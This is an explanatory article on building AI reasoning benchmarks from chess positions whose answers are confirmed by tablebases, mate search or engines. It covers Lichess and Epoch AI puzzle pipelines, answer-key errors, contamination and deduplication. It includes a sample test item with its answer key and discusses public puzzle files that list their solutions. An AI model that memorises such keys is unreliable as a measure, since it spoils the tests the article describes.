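# Building reasoning benchmarks from solver-verified positions in recorded games

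## What a solver-verified test item is

A reasoning benchmark is a set of questions used to test how well AI models, mostly large language models, work through problems. For most benchmarks, people write the answers or copy them from an exam. Builders of a solver-verified benchmark get them from a program. They take a position from a recorded game, run software that can determine the right move, and keep the position only if the result is certain. Each resulting question, called an item, consists of the position, an instruction that states what to find, and an answer key, which is the answer or set of answers that the scoring program accepts.

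Most of the examples come from chess because its rules are unambiguous and its solving software is free. The method also applies to Go and, more loosely, to logical formulas and mathematical proofs.

### Positions, values and solvers

A position is a complete description of a game at one moment, including whose turn it is. A game record is the stored sequence of moves from an actual game, and replaying part of it produces a position.

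The game value of a position is the result (win, draw or loss) that follows if both sides play perfectly from there. It can differ from the recorded result. In 1976, for example, Tigran Petrosian and Viktor Korchnoi drew a game after reaching a position that White could have won. Lichess, a free chess site, shows the win using an endgame tablebase, which stores the exact value of every position with few pieces on the board. A benchmark builder who used the players' result as the answer key would have wrongly labeled the position a draw.

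Game values come from minimax reasoning. A White win scores 1, a draw 0 and a Black win −1. A position takes the highest value among the positions one move away if White is to move, and the lowest if Black is to move. Working backwards from finished games with these rules gives every earlier position a value, which is a draw where neither side can force a win. The calculation must include every move because, as Plaat (2026) points out in *Learning to Play*, a move that looks harmless can hide a deep attack.

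An exact solver is a program that carries this reasoning to the end, by exhaustive search or by proof, so its answer is guaranteed to be correct. An engine, such as Stockfish for chess or KataGo for Go, is a strong playing program that stops searching at some point and estimates, usually correctly, who has the better position. ChessBase's *Cooks and finds with 8-piece tablebases* discusses a position from the 1998 World Under-18 Championship in which Black had exactly one winning move, with checkmate 370 moves away. After a minute on a modern laptop, a strong engine picked that move but rated Black only slightly better. A benchmark builder relying on the engine would have had the right move but no grounds for calling it a win.

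Some solvers also produce a certificate, which is evidence that a much simpler program can use to check the answer. For a chess win, a certificate would list a winning reply to every defence. A tablebase lookup returns only the answer, so the builder has to trust the table or compare it with an independent one.

### One item, worked through

White has a king on d6 and a pawn on e5. Black has only a king, on e8, and White is to move. A model would see something like this:

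> The chess position below is in Forsyth-Edwards Notation (FEN).
>
> 4k3/8/3K4/4P3/8/8/8/8 w - - 0 1
>
> White is to move. Exactly one move wins against every defence. Give that move as its starting square followed by its ending square, for example b1c3.

The answer key, which the model does not see, is d6e6. FEN describes the board row by row from the top, with digits for runs of empty squares, uppercase letters for White's pieces and lowercase letters for Black's. The "w" means White is to move. The remaining fields, which don't matter here, cover castling, en passant captures and two move counters.

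White wins if the pawn reaches e8 safely and becomes a queen. Black draws by capturing the pawn or by stalemate, which occurs when the player to move is not in check and has no legal move. Two kings cannot stand on neighbouring squares, so White's king cannot move to d7 or e7. White's own pawn occupies e5, which leaves White five king moves and one pawn move.

| White's move | Black's best reply | How play can continue | Game value |
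|---|---|---|---|
| Ke6 | Kd8 (Kf8 is its mirror image) | Kf7 Kd7, e6+ Kd8, e7+ Kd7, e8=Q+ | White wins |
| e6 | Kd8 | e7+ Ke8, Ke6 stalemate | Draw |
| Kd5 | Ke7 | e6 Ke8, Kd6 Kd8, e7+ Ke8, Ke6 stalemate | Draw |
| Kc6 | Ke7 | Kd5 Kd7, e6+ Ke7, Ke5 Ke8, Kd6 Kd8, then as above | Draw |
| Kc5 | Ke7 | Kd5 Kd7, then as after Kc6 | Draw |
| Kc7 | Ke7 | Kc6 Ke6, and Black captures the pawn | Draw |

White wins by bringing the king in front of the pawn before pushing it. After Ke6 the kings face each other with Black to move, so Black has to step aside and White's king takes control of e8. A page of annotated endings, *375 practical chess endings the pawn no 03*, gives this line and the stalemate that follows 1.e6. The four king moves that fail all let Black's king reach e7, where it keeps White's king off d6, e6 and f6.

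The pawn push illustrates minimax. After 1.e6 Black has two legal replies. Kf8 loses to Kd7, and the other draws. Minimax assumes Black chooses the better reply, so 1.e6 is a draw even if many opponents would play Kf8. The example also shows why a position must include whose turn it is. If the pieces were on the same squares after 1.e6 but it were White's turn, White would win by pushing the pawn to e7.

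Hand analysis of this sort is easy to get wrong, so it should be checked against a tablebase. According to *Chess endgame statistics*, Eugene Nalimov's 1998 tables already covered every ending with up to five pieces, and this one has three. The server documented in Lichess' *lila-tablebase* (2018) takes a FEN string and returns a result for the position and for each legal move. For this position, a correct table has to return "win" overall, "loss" for Ke6 and "draw" for the other five moves. Ke6 is the winning move, but it is labelled "loss" because the server evaluates each move from the side of the player who must reply. A script that overlooks this will discard the one correct answer. Debian documents a command-line tool that avoids this problem by listing winning and drawing moves separately, and for this position the winning list should contain only Ke6.

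### Why people build tests this way

Solver-verified test items don't need a person to grade the answers. *Chess Puzzles* (2025), from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, contains 100 positions. The model receives each position as a FEN string and submits its best move as four characters, which a program compares with the answer key. Testing a model on one puzzle usually takes a single call.

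The items are also easy to generate, and the supply is unlimited. Epoch AI's generator found roughly one suitable position in every five games it simulated, so a 100-item test requires about 500 simulated games. When Epoch AI published the puzzles in December 2025, the best frontier model scored below 40%, and the group noted that it could generate harder ones as models improved.

*BeyondBench* (Srivastava, Hussain and colleagues, 2025) relies even more heavily on fresh items. Its software generates new problems on each run, from more than 10^15 possible instances for each of 44 tasks. For the puzzle-like tasks, a solver then either confirms that a problem has only one solution or lists every solution, and the scoring program accepts any on the list. Using new problems protects against a model that has memorised particular questions, but not against one that has practised thousands of similar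 ones. Srivastava and colleagues do not try to prevent such practice, because they count a general method learned from similar problems as real learning.

### Where the positions come from

Logged positions, such as the Petrosian–Korchnoi ending, come from games that people played. They contain the kinds of difficulty that arise in real play, but the game records are often public, so a model may have been trained on them.

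Simulated positions come from games that programs played to supply test items. In Epoch AI's generator, the first six full moves are random, and then Stockfish plays on at a randomly chosen strength. Full-strength Stockfish then searches the game for positions with a single best move that the weaker player missed. Epoch AI says that none of these positions appears in any other source. Because the answer keys rest on an engine's evaluation, the puzzles are engine-checked but not solver-verified in the strict sense. Epoch AI also could not establish which version of Stockfish had made the puzzles, so nobody can rerun the original check exactly.

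Composed positions are problems that an author invented. Examples include the textbook position above and Richard Réti's famous 1921 study, in which White's king seems too far away to catch a runaway pawn but still saves the game. Composers aim for a single, surprising solution, so their problems make tidy test items, and the good ones are reprinted for a century.

### Four ways an item can be bad

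An item's answer key may be wrong. Exact solvers make this rarer, but a builder can still misread the output or give the solver a slightly different question from the one the model gets. Land (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, traced errors in seven preference and multiple-choice benchmarks partly to mechanical labelling rules and partly to mistakes that builders copied unchanged from older datasets.

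Wrong answer keys affect a ranking most when the scores are close. *From Small to Large* (2026) describes an audit of 612 medical questions in which Claude Opus 5.5 flagged 136 keys. A second reviewer, instructed to defend the published answer, still rejected the key in 125 cases. The audit was done by models, and most of the 612 were questions that models had missed or disagreed on, so the share of rejected keys tells us little about the benchmark as a whole. Dropping the 125 questions raised the accuracy of all twelve models by two to three points and changed their order only by separating two that had tied. *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (2026), about tests of which meaning a word has in a sentence, concludes that a few percent of wrong labels start to decide the order once the leading systems are within a point of one another.

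An item can also have more than one right answer. Suppose the worked example continues 1.Ke6 Kd8, and a builder takes the next item from this position, two plies later (a ply is one move by one player). White now has three winning moves: Kf7, Kd6 and Kf6. Only Kf7 makes progress, but the other two also keep the win. Unless the instruction specifies the quickest win, an answer key that lists only Kf7 would wrongly penalize a model for playing either of the others. The builder has to choose a criterion of uniqueness and state it.

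A model can guess the answer to some items without calculating anything. In the worked example, a model that picks at random among the six legal moves is right one time in six, and one that follows only the slogan "king before pawn" does better. Epoch AI removes positions in which the best move captures an undefended piece, or takes a more valuable piece with a less valuable one, because these moves usually just punish an obvious blunder. For multiple-choice tests, *BenchMarker* (2026) offers a toolkit that uses language models to check for such shortcuts, writing errors, and signs that a question has leaked.

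The last fault is contamination, which means that the model was exposed in training to the test items, or to material close enough to give their answers away. The king-and-pawn position has a certain and unique key, but any model trained on a beginner's endgame book has probably been exposed to it. The position therefore helps explain the method but would be of little use in a test.

### Formulas and proofs as positions

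Propositional satisfiability, or SAT, asks whether the variables in a logical formula can be set to true or false so that the whole formula is true. For example, a formula might have three conditions: a or b; not-a or c; not-b or not-c. A solver fixes some variables, works out the consequences and backs up when it hits a contradiction. The formula and the values fixed so far correspond to a game position, and the stored log of the run corresponds to a game record. Before the solver fixes anything, this formula has two solutions. Once the solver sets a to true, the second condition forces c to be true, and the third then forces b to be false. A builder who cuts the log just after a is set to true gets an item with one right answer. The completed assignment is its own certificate, because anyone can substitute the values and check.

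A formal proof is written in a language that a computer can check, such as Lean. The position is the proof state, which consists of the facts available and the goals still to be proved. Each step turns one proof state into the next, and the finished proof is the record.

SAT differs from chess in several ways. It has no opponent, so nothing corresponds to Black's choice of the most stubborn reply, and "draw" has no meaning. A SAT solver can take back a bad decision, which a chess player cannot. A SAT item also needs no record. Srivastava and colleagues generated their SAT problems randomly, with three to eight variables and five to twenty clauses (the separate conditions that make up the formula).

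Proofs fit the model even less well. A proof checker can confirm that a sequence of steps reaches the goal, but no program can decide for every mathematical statement whether a proof exists, so a benchmark builder can seldom show that an alternative first step fails. Finished proofs also tend to leave out dead ends. Someone has already reached the goal from every proof state on the path of a completed proof, whereas a position from a chess record may be won, drawn or lost.

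## Choosing game records and sampling positions from them

Chess is the easiest game to start with because Lichess publishes its game records for free. By July 2026 its files held 7,949,495,674 rated games of standard chess, split by month from January 2013 onwards. The compressed files total 2.51 terabytes, but one month is plenty for a benchmark. The June 2026 file contains 86 million games and takes up 28 gigabytes, or about 200 gigabytes when unpacked. The copy on Hugging Face, a site for sharing datasets and models, is Lichess' *standard-chess-games* (2024). Its CC0 licence waives copyright, so a builder can republish positions without permission.

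### What a record holds

A Lichess record lists the moves, the players' names and ratings, the result, the time control (how long each player had to think), how the game ended and a code for the opening. Records since April 2017 also give the time left on the clock after each move.

About 6% of the games also include Stockfish evaluations, so a builder can skip the first pass through those games. Buffett, a developer who wrote his own scanner, found that searching 50,000 nodes (positions the engine examines) took about a tenth of a second. At that speed, evaluating every position in 100,000 games of 70 plies each would take about eight days. The 6% are probably not a random sample, since players mostly request analysis for games that interest them.

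Lichess reports that its stored data contains incorrect results for 12 March 2021, after a fire in a data centre, and incorrect evaluations for parts of December 2016, July 2020 and August 2020. Benchmark builders should skip the three months with incorrect evaluations unless they plan to recompute the evaluations.

Lichess also offers 1.1 million games from tournaments it broadcast, almost all with evaluations. The players are stronger on average and the games are better known, which is a drawback for a test.

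Go servers keep similar archives, usually in Smart Game Format, a text format that stores the board size, rules, handicap and moves. The header matters more than in chess because rule sets differ on scoring and repeated positions, and komi, the points White receives for moving second, can decide who is winning. Many games end in resignation, which leaves no settled final position to compare an answer with. Terms of reuse vary, so a builder has to check each server's terms.

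Game records also come from programs. Lichess gives software-run accounts the title BOT, so a benchmark builder can include or exclude their games. KataGo's developers publish games that the engine played against itself in training.

### How Lichess makes puzzles

Lichess has already extracted puzzles from its own game archive, and using that puzzle file is the obvious shortcut for a benchmark builder.

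1. Take games that already have Stockfish evaluations. Lichess has gone through 600 million.
2. Pick out the interesting positions. According to a user of the Lichess forum, every puzzle that doesn't end in checkmate starts with a blunder by the opponent.
3. Search each candidate again with Stockfish, this time to 40 million nodes, or 800 times Buffett's limit.
4. Keep the candidate if the engine's first choice is far better than its second. Then play that move and the opponent's best reply, and apply the same test to the solver's next move. Feng, Veeriah and colleagues (2025), in *Generating Creative Chess Puzzles*, describe this step, which they adapted for their own work.
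5. Tag the puzzle by theme and publish it. Users' attempts give it a difficulty rating, and their votes give it a popularity score.

An early plan for the Lichess puzzle generator was for people to review every candidate by hand. With millions of puzzles, players' votes are the only human check most of them get.

By late July 2026 the puzzle file held 6,057,356 puzzles, about one for every 99 analysed games. At that rate, 1,000 puzzles would require 99,000 analysed games, or roughly 1.65 million rated games if 6% have evaluations. The June 2026 game file should yield about 52,000 puzzles. Lichess estimates that producing its puzzles took more than 100 years of processor time, or about nine minutes per published puzzle. Producing 1,000 would therefore take about six days on a single processor core.

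Older descriptions of the Lichess puzzle dataset give 300 million as the number of source games. The dataset card that Lichess updated in January 2026 lists 5.7 million puzzles but uses the 300 million figure only for the initial set. Dividing 300 million games by 5.7 million puzzles gives one puzzle per 53 games, which is nearly twice the real rate.

Each position (FEN) stored in the puzzle file comes before the opponent's blunder, and the first move in the list is the blunder itself, so a model shown the stored FEN would be choosing a move for the wrong side. In puzzle 00sO1, for example, the stored FEN has Black to move. Black's king moves from b8 to c7, and the solver, playing White, then has to find the bishop check on a5 that uncovers an attack on a rook.

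### How Epoch AI's generator works

Epoch AI simulates its own games and keeps positions where a weakened Stockfish missed the single best move. Each game starts with random moves that take it out of known opening theory, so a model can't rely on memorised openings. Varying Stockfish's strength from game to game produces many kinds of mistakes. Every five games yield about one usable position, so 1,000 items need about 5,000 simulated games.

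| Source of positions | Needed for one item | Needed for 1,000 items |
|---|---|---|
| Lichess puzzles | 99 analysed games | 99,000 analysed games |
| Epoch AI's generator | 5 simulated games | 5,000 simulated games |
| Random positions from Lichess games | 23 positions | 23,000 positions |

The last row comes from Feng and colleagues, who found that 4.32% of a million positions from ordinary Lichess games had a unique best move by their test, compared with 95.25% of Lichess puzzles. At the 4.32% rate, a 70-ply game has about three such positions, so the 99 games behind one Lichess puzzle contain about 300, of which Lichess publishes one.

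Many of the others are presumably recaptures, where a player who has just lost a piece takes one back. Lichess also rejects positions where the winning advantage is too small, and it uses a stricter margin for uniqueness than Feng and colleagues did. Epoch AI asks for only one good move, and its weaker player often errs. This probably explains most of the twentyfold difference in yield, so a high yield isn't evidence of a better generator.

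### What the filters do to the sample

Almost all puzzles that pass the Lichess filter end in checkmate or a clear advantage for the solver. The exceptions are puzzles in which the player has to save a losing position, and Lichess' *Puzzle Themes* listed 43,030 of these in August 2026, out of about 6.35 million puzzles. A model that assumes there is a win to find is therefore right more than 99% of the time, but a player in a real game has no such assurance.

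The simplest correction is to set quotas. The 43,030 defensive puzzles are more than enough to fill a quarter or a third of a 1,000-item test. A builder can also draw positions at random, whether or not a player has just blundered, and keep those whose answer is certain. This takes about 23 positions per item before any further filtering, which is manageable.

Epoch AI's items have a different bias, because the simulated player failed all of them. These failures are only weak evidence that the items are difficult. Stockfish lowers its strength partly by choosing a worse move at random, so it can miss a move that a beginner would find. Epoch AI judges that its puzzles range from somewhat straightforward to somewhat difficult.

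People play the same openings and fall into the same traps, so a random sample of positions from human games will include many that differ by only a pawn move or two. Capping the number of items per opening code removes most of these near-duplicates. The puzzle file names the opening only for puzzles that start before move 20, so for later positions the builder has to look up the original game.

**Several items from one game.** Two positions taken four plies apart share most of their pieces and often the same idea, so a model that solves one will tend to solve the other. If a test has N items, with m from each game, and answers within a game have correlation ρ, the test is about as informative as

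N / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent items. With 1,000 items, five per game and a correlation of 0.3, that comes to about 455. The builder would be reporting error bars for a test twice as large as the real one. Taking one item per game avoids the problem, and the puzzle file makes this easy because each row links to its source game.

It's also better to draw a game first and then a position within it. If the builder draws from a pool of all positions, a game of 120 plies is three times as likely to supply an item as a game of 40.

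Games can be selected by the players' ratings. Lichess restricted an earlier puzzle set to games whose players averaged above 2000, a strong club level, because weaker games had produced positions that came from unsound play on both sides and were unlikely to arise in normal play. The Elite Database, announced on the Lichess forum, keeps only games between a player rated at least 2400 and one rated at least 2200. The current Lichess puzzle set includes a much broader range of players. By an earlier count from Lichess, 783,611 of about 5.8 million puzzles came from titled players' games, and only 3,140 came from games by the world's best players.

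Stronger players make fewer and subtler mistakes, but their games are also the ones that books and websites reproduce. Sampling across rating bands seems safer than sampling only the strongest or weakest players.

Time pressure distorts the sample as well. In an example record published by Lichess, White has two seconds left after a 13th move that worsens the evaluation from −0.12 to −4.14. A mistake like that is weak evidence of how hard the position was. Excluding the fastest games and checking the clock both help. Another approach is to predict mistakes instead of looking for them in the records. A training tool described on Lichess uses Maia, a family of models that imitate human play, to estimate how likely a player of a given rating is to find the best move.

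**Phase and material.** The choice of solver can bias the sample more than any of this. Tablebases cover only positions with few pieces, so a builder who insists on exact answers will get a test made mostly of endgames. That may be acceptable, but the builder should report it. If the solver allows a choice, one workable plan for 1,000 items is to take 250 from each of four bands: up to 7 pieces, 8 to 15, 16 to 23, and 24 to 32. Within each band, the builder can balance pawn endings, rook endings, positions with queens and so on.

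### Removing duplicates and mirror images

Comparing FEN strings catches only exact copies. The king-and-pawn position in the worked example has a mirror image with White's king on e6, the pawn on d5 and Black's king on d8. The winning move becomes e6d6 instead of d6e6, but the problem is the same. Swapping the colours gives another copy, where Black has the pawn and plays d3e3.

The remedy is to convert every position to a standard form before comparing:

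- Delete the two move counters.
- If Black is to move, flip the board top to bottom and swap the colours, so that White always moves.
- If neither side can still castle, write out the left-right mirror image too, and keep whichever of the two strings comes first in alphabetical order.

Positions without pawns have eight equivalent versions, since neither rotating nor reflecting the board changes anything. If two positions have the same standard form, the benchmark should keep only one of them. The standard form is only for comparison, so the item can keep its original orientation.

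That still leaves near-copies, such as two positions that differ by one irrelevant pawn. Feng and colleagues faced a similar problem when a model they were training to invent puzzles began to repeat the same one. They counted the single-character edits needed to turn one board string into another and required at least six. This test can accept mirror images if positions aren't first converted to the standard form. The mirrored king-and-pawn position just passes, because two digits change in each of three rows, making exactly six edits.

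Setting the threshold takes some judgement, because six edits can create a completely different problem in a four-piece endgame but may only shuffle a few pawns in a crowded middlegame. Moving one pawn by one square can also turn a win into a draw, and such a pair is worth keeping if the builder wants to test whether a model calculates or goes by appearance. The builder should include these pairs deliberately and count each pair as one unit when calculating error bars.

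### What human games offer and what they cost

The usual argument for logged positions is that they are realistic, and the evidence for this is mixed. Feng and colleagues asked eight strong players to rate puzzles from several sources, ten from each, on a scale from 0 to 3. For realism, puzzles from chess books scored 2.74, Lichess puzzles, which come from real games, scored 2.53, and puzzles generated by the researchers' model and selected by a program scored 2.28. These gaps are about as large as the spread in the ratings, or smaller, and all the puzzles had passed a filter for surprising solutions, which favours odd positions. Still, a position from a real game won't necessarily look more natural than one from a book. The comparison did not include Epoch AI's positions, some of which probably look strange to a chess player because their games start with twelve random plies.

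A stronger argument for recorded games is the data from people attempting puzzles made from them. When the current puzzle system launched, Lichess' *New Puzzles are here!* reported three million attempts a day, more testing than any benchmark builder could pay for. These attempts give each well-used puzzle a difficulty rating based on human results. Simulated positions start without this data.

The Lichess puzzle file lists each solution next to its position, and Lichess places the puzzles in the public domain, so anyone may train on them. Feng and colleagues trained their generators on 4.36 million of them. A high score on a sample from this file could therefore reflect training on the same positions and solutions.

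A builder who wants positions from human games that models are less likely to have seen can run the pipeline on the newest monthly file and discard any game that already appears in the puzzle set. The new puzzles will have no human ratings, because nobody has attempted them yet. This method also works only for models whose training ended before that month.

### Positional items

The methods described so far favour tactics, which are short forcing sequences that win material or give checkmate. But much of chess skill is positional, such as improving a badly placed piece or stopping the opponent's plan before it starts. Such moves rarely pass a uniqueness filter because the gain is small. In Metge against Nagy, a tournament game that Lichess provides as a sample, Stockfish's top choice on move 11 was the quiet pawn move a3. White moved a rook instead, and the evaluation fell by only 65 centipawns.

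At that scale, the engine's top move is unstable. Lichess also publishes a file of 394,669,566 positions with stored evaluations, and its sample entry shows three searches of the same position. Two rank a bishop move first, while the third ranks a pawn move 4 centipawns above it. An answer key based on any one of these searches would be close to arbitrary.

Lichess' *Open sourced positional puzzles*, a blog post, describes how its author and three very strong players mined part of the game archive for positional puzzles. They collected 2,200 positions, sorted by theme and rated for difficulty, which anyone may use. The set is a reasonable size for a benchmark, though much smaller than the six million tactical puzzles. Because the choice of positions involved human judgement, a builder should recheck every key and expect to accept more than one answer in some positions.

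The main puzzle set offers a partial substitute. Lichess tags 261,064 puzzles, about 4%, as containing a quiet move, which gives no check, captures nothing and makes no immediate threat to capture. A model can't find quiet moves by trying forcing moves first. These puzzles are still tactical, because the quiet move prepares a threat that the opponent cannot stop. An engine can therefore confirm the answer by a wide margin.

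## Verifying chess positions with tablebases, mate search and engines

The certainty of a program's answer to a chess item depends mainly on how many pieces are left on the board. The table lists the three available methods from most to least certain.

| Method | What a result establishes | Where it works |
|---|---|---|
| Endgame tablebase | The game value of the position and of every move | Up to seven pieces, and some positions with eight |
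| Completed mate search | Whether one side can force checkmate within a set number of moves | Any position, but only short mates are practical |
| Engine evaluation | An estimate, usually right | Any position |

A completed mate search is as reliable as a tablebase, but it can prove only forced checkmates, not draws or slower wins.

### Building a tablebase backwards

Tablebases come from retrograde analysis, in which a program starts from checkmate and works backwards. For king and queen against king, with White holding the queen, the steps are:

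1. List every legal placement of the three pieces, once with White to move and once with Black to move.
2. Mark the positions where Black is in checkmate as lost for Black.
3. Find every position where White can move to one marked lost, and mark it as won for White.
4. Find every position where Black has a legal move but all of them lead to positions marked won for White. Mark it as lost for Black.
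5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until nothing new turns up. Whatever is still unmarked is a draw.

Suppose White has a king on c5 and a queen on h7, Black has a king on c8, and White is to move. After Kc6, Black can only play Kb8 or Kd8, and the queen mates on b7 or d7. The program finds this line in reverse. It first marks the two mates, then the positions one ply before them. It can then mark the position after Kc6, because both of Black's moves lead to marked positions. On the next pass, it marks the starting position as a win in three plies.

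Captures and promotions lead to endings stored in other tables, so the program has to solve those endings before it can build the current table. Lichess' *Op1*, an announcement of new eight-piece tables, gives the example of king, rook and three pawns against king, rook and pawn. Solving this ending correctly requires 175 other eight-piece endings. Considering only promotions to queens would reduce that number to 8 but make some of the values wrong.

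The standard tablebase set is Syzygy, which Bojun Guo and Ronald de Man extended to seven pieces in 2018. The seven-piece tables cover 423,836,835,667,331 positions in 18.4 terabytes, according to revoof's *7-piece Syzygy tablebases are complete*. Most benchmark builders can manage with the smaller files and query seven-piece positions online through Lichess. The five-piece files take about one gigabyte and the six-piece files another 160.

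Full eight-piece tables don't exist yet, but the Op1 tables cover the eight-piece positions in which a white pawn and a black pawn block each other's path on the same file. These are only 1.3% of all eight-piece positions but about half of those that arise in games. One such position arose in the ninth game of the 1984 world championship match between Karpov and Kasparov. Analysts needed about thirty years to establish that the bishop move 66...Bh1 was Black's only way to draw, and a table lookup now confirms it.

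### Reading a lookup correctly

A tablebase lookup can return only the game value (win, draw or loss) or the value and a distance. Distance to mate counts the moves to checkmate. Distance to zeroing, which the Syzygy files store, counts the plies to checkmate or to a capture or pawn move that keeps the win. Captures and pawn moves reset the counter for the fifty-move rule, which lets a player claim a draw after each side has made fifty moves without a capture or pawn move.

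The distance to mate and the distance to the next reset of the fifty-move counter can favour different moves. With White's king on b6 and queen on c2, and Black's king on b8 and rook on d1, White mates in two with Qc7+ and Qb7. The Syzygy files rank capturing the rook first because it resets the counter at once, although mate then takes longer. The answer key for a quickest-mate item must therefore come from a distance-to-mate table or a mate search. Free distance-to-mate tables stop at six pieces, since the seven-piece set went offline after a ransomware attack in 2021. The game value is enough for items where any move that keeps the win is correct.

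The fifty-move rule turns some theoretical wins into draws. The documentation for a widely used Python library, python-chess' *Syzygy endgame tablebase probing*, lists five possible results instead of three:

- 2 is a win and −2 a loss.
- 0 is a draw.
- 1 is a "cursed win": the player can force mate, but the opponent can claim a draw first.
- −1 is a "blessed loss", the same situation from the other side.

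Some cursed wins are very long. In one seven-piece position, Black can hold out for 1,034 plies before White makes a winning capture. *Tablebase revelations* (2026) links to an eight-piece position that takes 584 moves to win. A benchmark that includes such positions has to state whether the 50-move rule applies, so it is simpler to leave them out.

The lookup also treats the fifty-move counter as zero, although it is often higher in a position from the middle of a game. In python-chess' own example, White has a king, bishop and knight against a lone king, and Black is to move. The lookup returns −2, a loss for Black, with a distance of 53 plies. If the FEN showed that 60 plies had passed without a capture or pawn move, Black could claim a draw at 100, before the mate at 113, but the library would still return −2. Distances can also be off by one, so the win is safe only if the counter and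 the distance add up to 99 or less. The easiest fix is to set the counter to zero in the published item.

Syzygy tables also leave out positions where castling is still possible. Deleting the castling rights to make a lookup succeed changes the position.

### Mate search as proof

To force mate, White needs only one good move at each turn, but it has to work against every legal reply. A completed search that finds a mate therefore produces a tree with one move at each of White's turns, every legal move at each of Black's, and checkmate at the end of every branch. This tree is a certificate, so checking it doesn't require repeating the search.

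Suppose both sides always have 30 legal moves. A mate in three lasts five plies, which gives 30⁵, or 24.3 million, possible sequences. A proof of the mate contains only 30², or 900, of them, because it includes just one White move in each position. To show that there is no mate in three, the program has to consider every White move and find one adequate defence to each, which means at least 30³, or 27,000, sequences.

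Some programs save time by trying only checks for the attacker. Any mate this search finds is real, because the attacker can choose to play those checks and the search still tries every defence. If it finds nothing, there may still be a mate that includes a quiet (non-checking) move. In the queen ending above, a checks-only search for a mate in two fails because the solution starts with the quiet king move Kc6. A builder can therefore use checks-only search to find mates, but not to show that there is no second mating move.

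Leaving out defences is worse, since one missing reply can make a false mate look forced. Ordinary engines take shortcuts when searching both the attacker's and the defender's moves. *Do programming languages still matter to your AI coding agent teammate?* (2026), a study of AI-written chess engines, mentions two common ones. Null-move pruning abandons a line if the player to move would be doing well enough even after passing. Late-move reductions search less promising moves less deeply. An engine's mate announcement is nearly always right, but the builder should still check the line with a program that tries every reply.

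The checker also has to generate legal moves correctly. The usual test is perft, which counts every legal move sequence of a given length and compares the total with a published figure. From the starting position there are 20 sequences of one ply, 400 of two and 8,902 of three. Positions with castling, promotions and en passant captures make better tests, because move generators most often get those moves wrong.

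### Positions that only an engine can check

Most positions from real games have too many pieces for a tablebase and no short forced mate. Going from seven to eight pieces multiplies the number of legal positions by about 90, and an ordinary middlegame has more than 20 pieces. If the best move in such a position wins a knight, only an engine's evaluation supports the claim that it also wins the game.

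The builder limits an engine's search by depth, which is a nominal number of plies, or by nodes. Raising the limit can change the answer. In the late 1990s, the program DarkThought still switched to a new best move in an average of 13.7% of positions when its search reached the 14th ply. For DarkThought and another program, Crafty, 30% to 50% of all new best moves were moves the program had never ranked first before.

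Even modern engines can give badly wrong scores at shallow search depths. *Not all Chess960 positions are equally complex* (2025) used Stockfish 17.1 to evaluate the starting positions of Chess960, a variant that shuffles the back-rank pieces. The highest score was 5.89 pawns at depth 10, about 1.16 at depth 15, and 0.81 at depth 30. None of the top three positions at depth 10 was still in the top three at depth 20 or beyond.

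These were the most extreme scores among 960 positions, so they exaggerate how unstable a typical evaluation is. But a benchmark builder also selects extremes, because a filter that keeps positions where one move is far ahead will keep some where the engine has overrated that move or underrated another. The error rate can therefore be higher among the selected positions than among positions in general, so a deeper search after selection is essential.

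Searching deeper helps less with fortresses, positions where one side has more material but can't make progress. For example, a white king, dark-squared bishop and a-pawn only draw against a black king on a8, because the bishop can't drive the king from the light-coloured corner. Tablebases cover this case, but in a fortress with many more pieces and a locked pawn chain, an engine may keep reporting a large advantage at every depth it can reach.

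Long quiet plans cause the opposite error. The winning side may need dozens of moves to regroup before anything changes, so the engine scores the position as nearly equal, as in the under-18 championship ending with mate 370 moves away. In 2023 Michael Adams and Hannes Stefánsson drew a nine-piece ending that White could have won, according to an extension of the Op1 tables. A builder can screen for both problems by having the engine play both sides from the position. If a supposed win ends in a draw, or the score stays flat for 50 moves, the builder should drop the item.

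### How often engine-checked keys are wrong

No good estimate exists. The published figures measure related things, and they suggest that errors are rare in clear tactical positions.

*Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) tested Leela Chess Zero, a neural-network engine, for contradictions in its evaluations. If Leela's chosen move is best, the evaluation should barely change after that move is played. On a scale from −1 (loss) to 1 (win), it changed by more than 0.5 in about 120 of 400,000 positions (0.03%) searched with 400 nodes each. In one position from a master game, Leela's chosen rook move let the opponent force mate.

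The 0.03% leaves out every position that Leela misjudged consistently, so the true error rate at that setting was probably higher. But 400 nodes is a very small search. Lichess uses 40 million for its puzzles, although its engine's nodes aren't directly comparable to Leela's. When Fluri and his coauthors gave Leela eight times as many nodes, the number of contradictions fell by a factor of 3 to 6.6.

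Stockfish does well on similar tests when it has enough time. *Beyond Accuracy* (Hu, Cao and colleagues, 2025) recounts an early study that found many contradictions at depth 10. *Re-evaluating Metamorphic Testing of Chess Engines* (Martin, Khelladi and colleagues, 2025) repeats that study with deeper searches and positions from real games, and finds the engine much more consistent. It concludes that this kind of testing isn't yet an effective way to find faults in Stockfish. However, an engine that gives consistent evaluations can still be wrong about a fortress.

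*Generalization or Memorization?* (Tang, 2026) tested Stockfish 18 on 600 positions from mate-in-one, mate-in-two and mate-in-three puzzles. Stockfish found a correct move every time, even with only 0.05 seconds per position. The test was partly circular, because the paper also used Stockfish to check whether moves that differed from the Lichess solution were acceptable.

Simple endings also seem to cause few practical errors. In the forum thread *Tablebase suggestion*, Jouni Uski posted the results of 50,000 fast games between Stockfish with six-piece tables and Stockfish without them. The version with tables won 182 more games than it lost, a difference within the margin of error. But many games are decided before six pieces remain, so this result is weak evidence about the difficult endings a benchmark builder would choose.

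An error rate below 1% seems a fair planning assumption for tactical items with a wide margin and a deep second search, but it is a guess. There isn't enough evidence to make even a guess for positional items.

Builders can measure the error rate of engine-generated answer keys on positions with seven or fewer pieces, where tablebases give exact answers. They can take 1,000 such candidate positions, turn off the engine's access to tablebases, generate keys in the usual way and compare them with the exact answers. If there are no mismatches, the error rate for these positions is below about 0.3%, with 95% confidence. This bound doesn't apply to crowded middlegames, but a high error rate would show that the engine settings are too weak.

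### A checking procedure

For each item that depends on an engine:

1. **Search the position with a fixed number of nodes on a single thread.** Ask for at least the two best moves, because an engine that reports only one gives no margin.
2. **Repeat with at least ten times as many nodes,** after clearing the engine's memory. Reject the item if the best move changes or its lead falls below the chosen margin.
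3. **Search the colour-swapped position.** The evaluations should match once the sides are reversed.
4. **Use a second engine with a different design.** Leela is a natural partner for Stockfish because it uses another search method and a different kind of network. Reject disagreements unless a tablebase or mate search can settle them.
5. **Follow the main line, and probe a tablebase when seven pieces remain.** If the engine claimed a win and the table gives a draw, the item fails. Agreement confirms only that line, since the defender could have chosen another.
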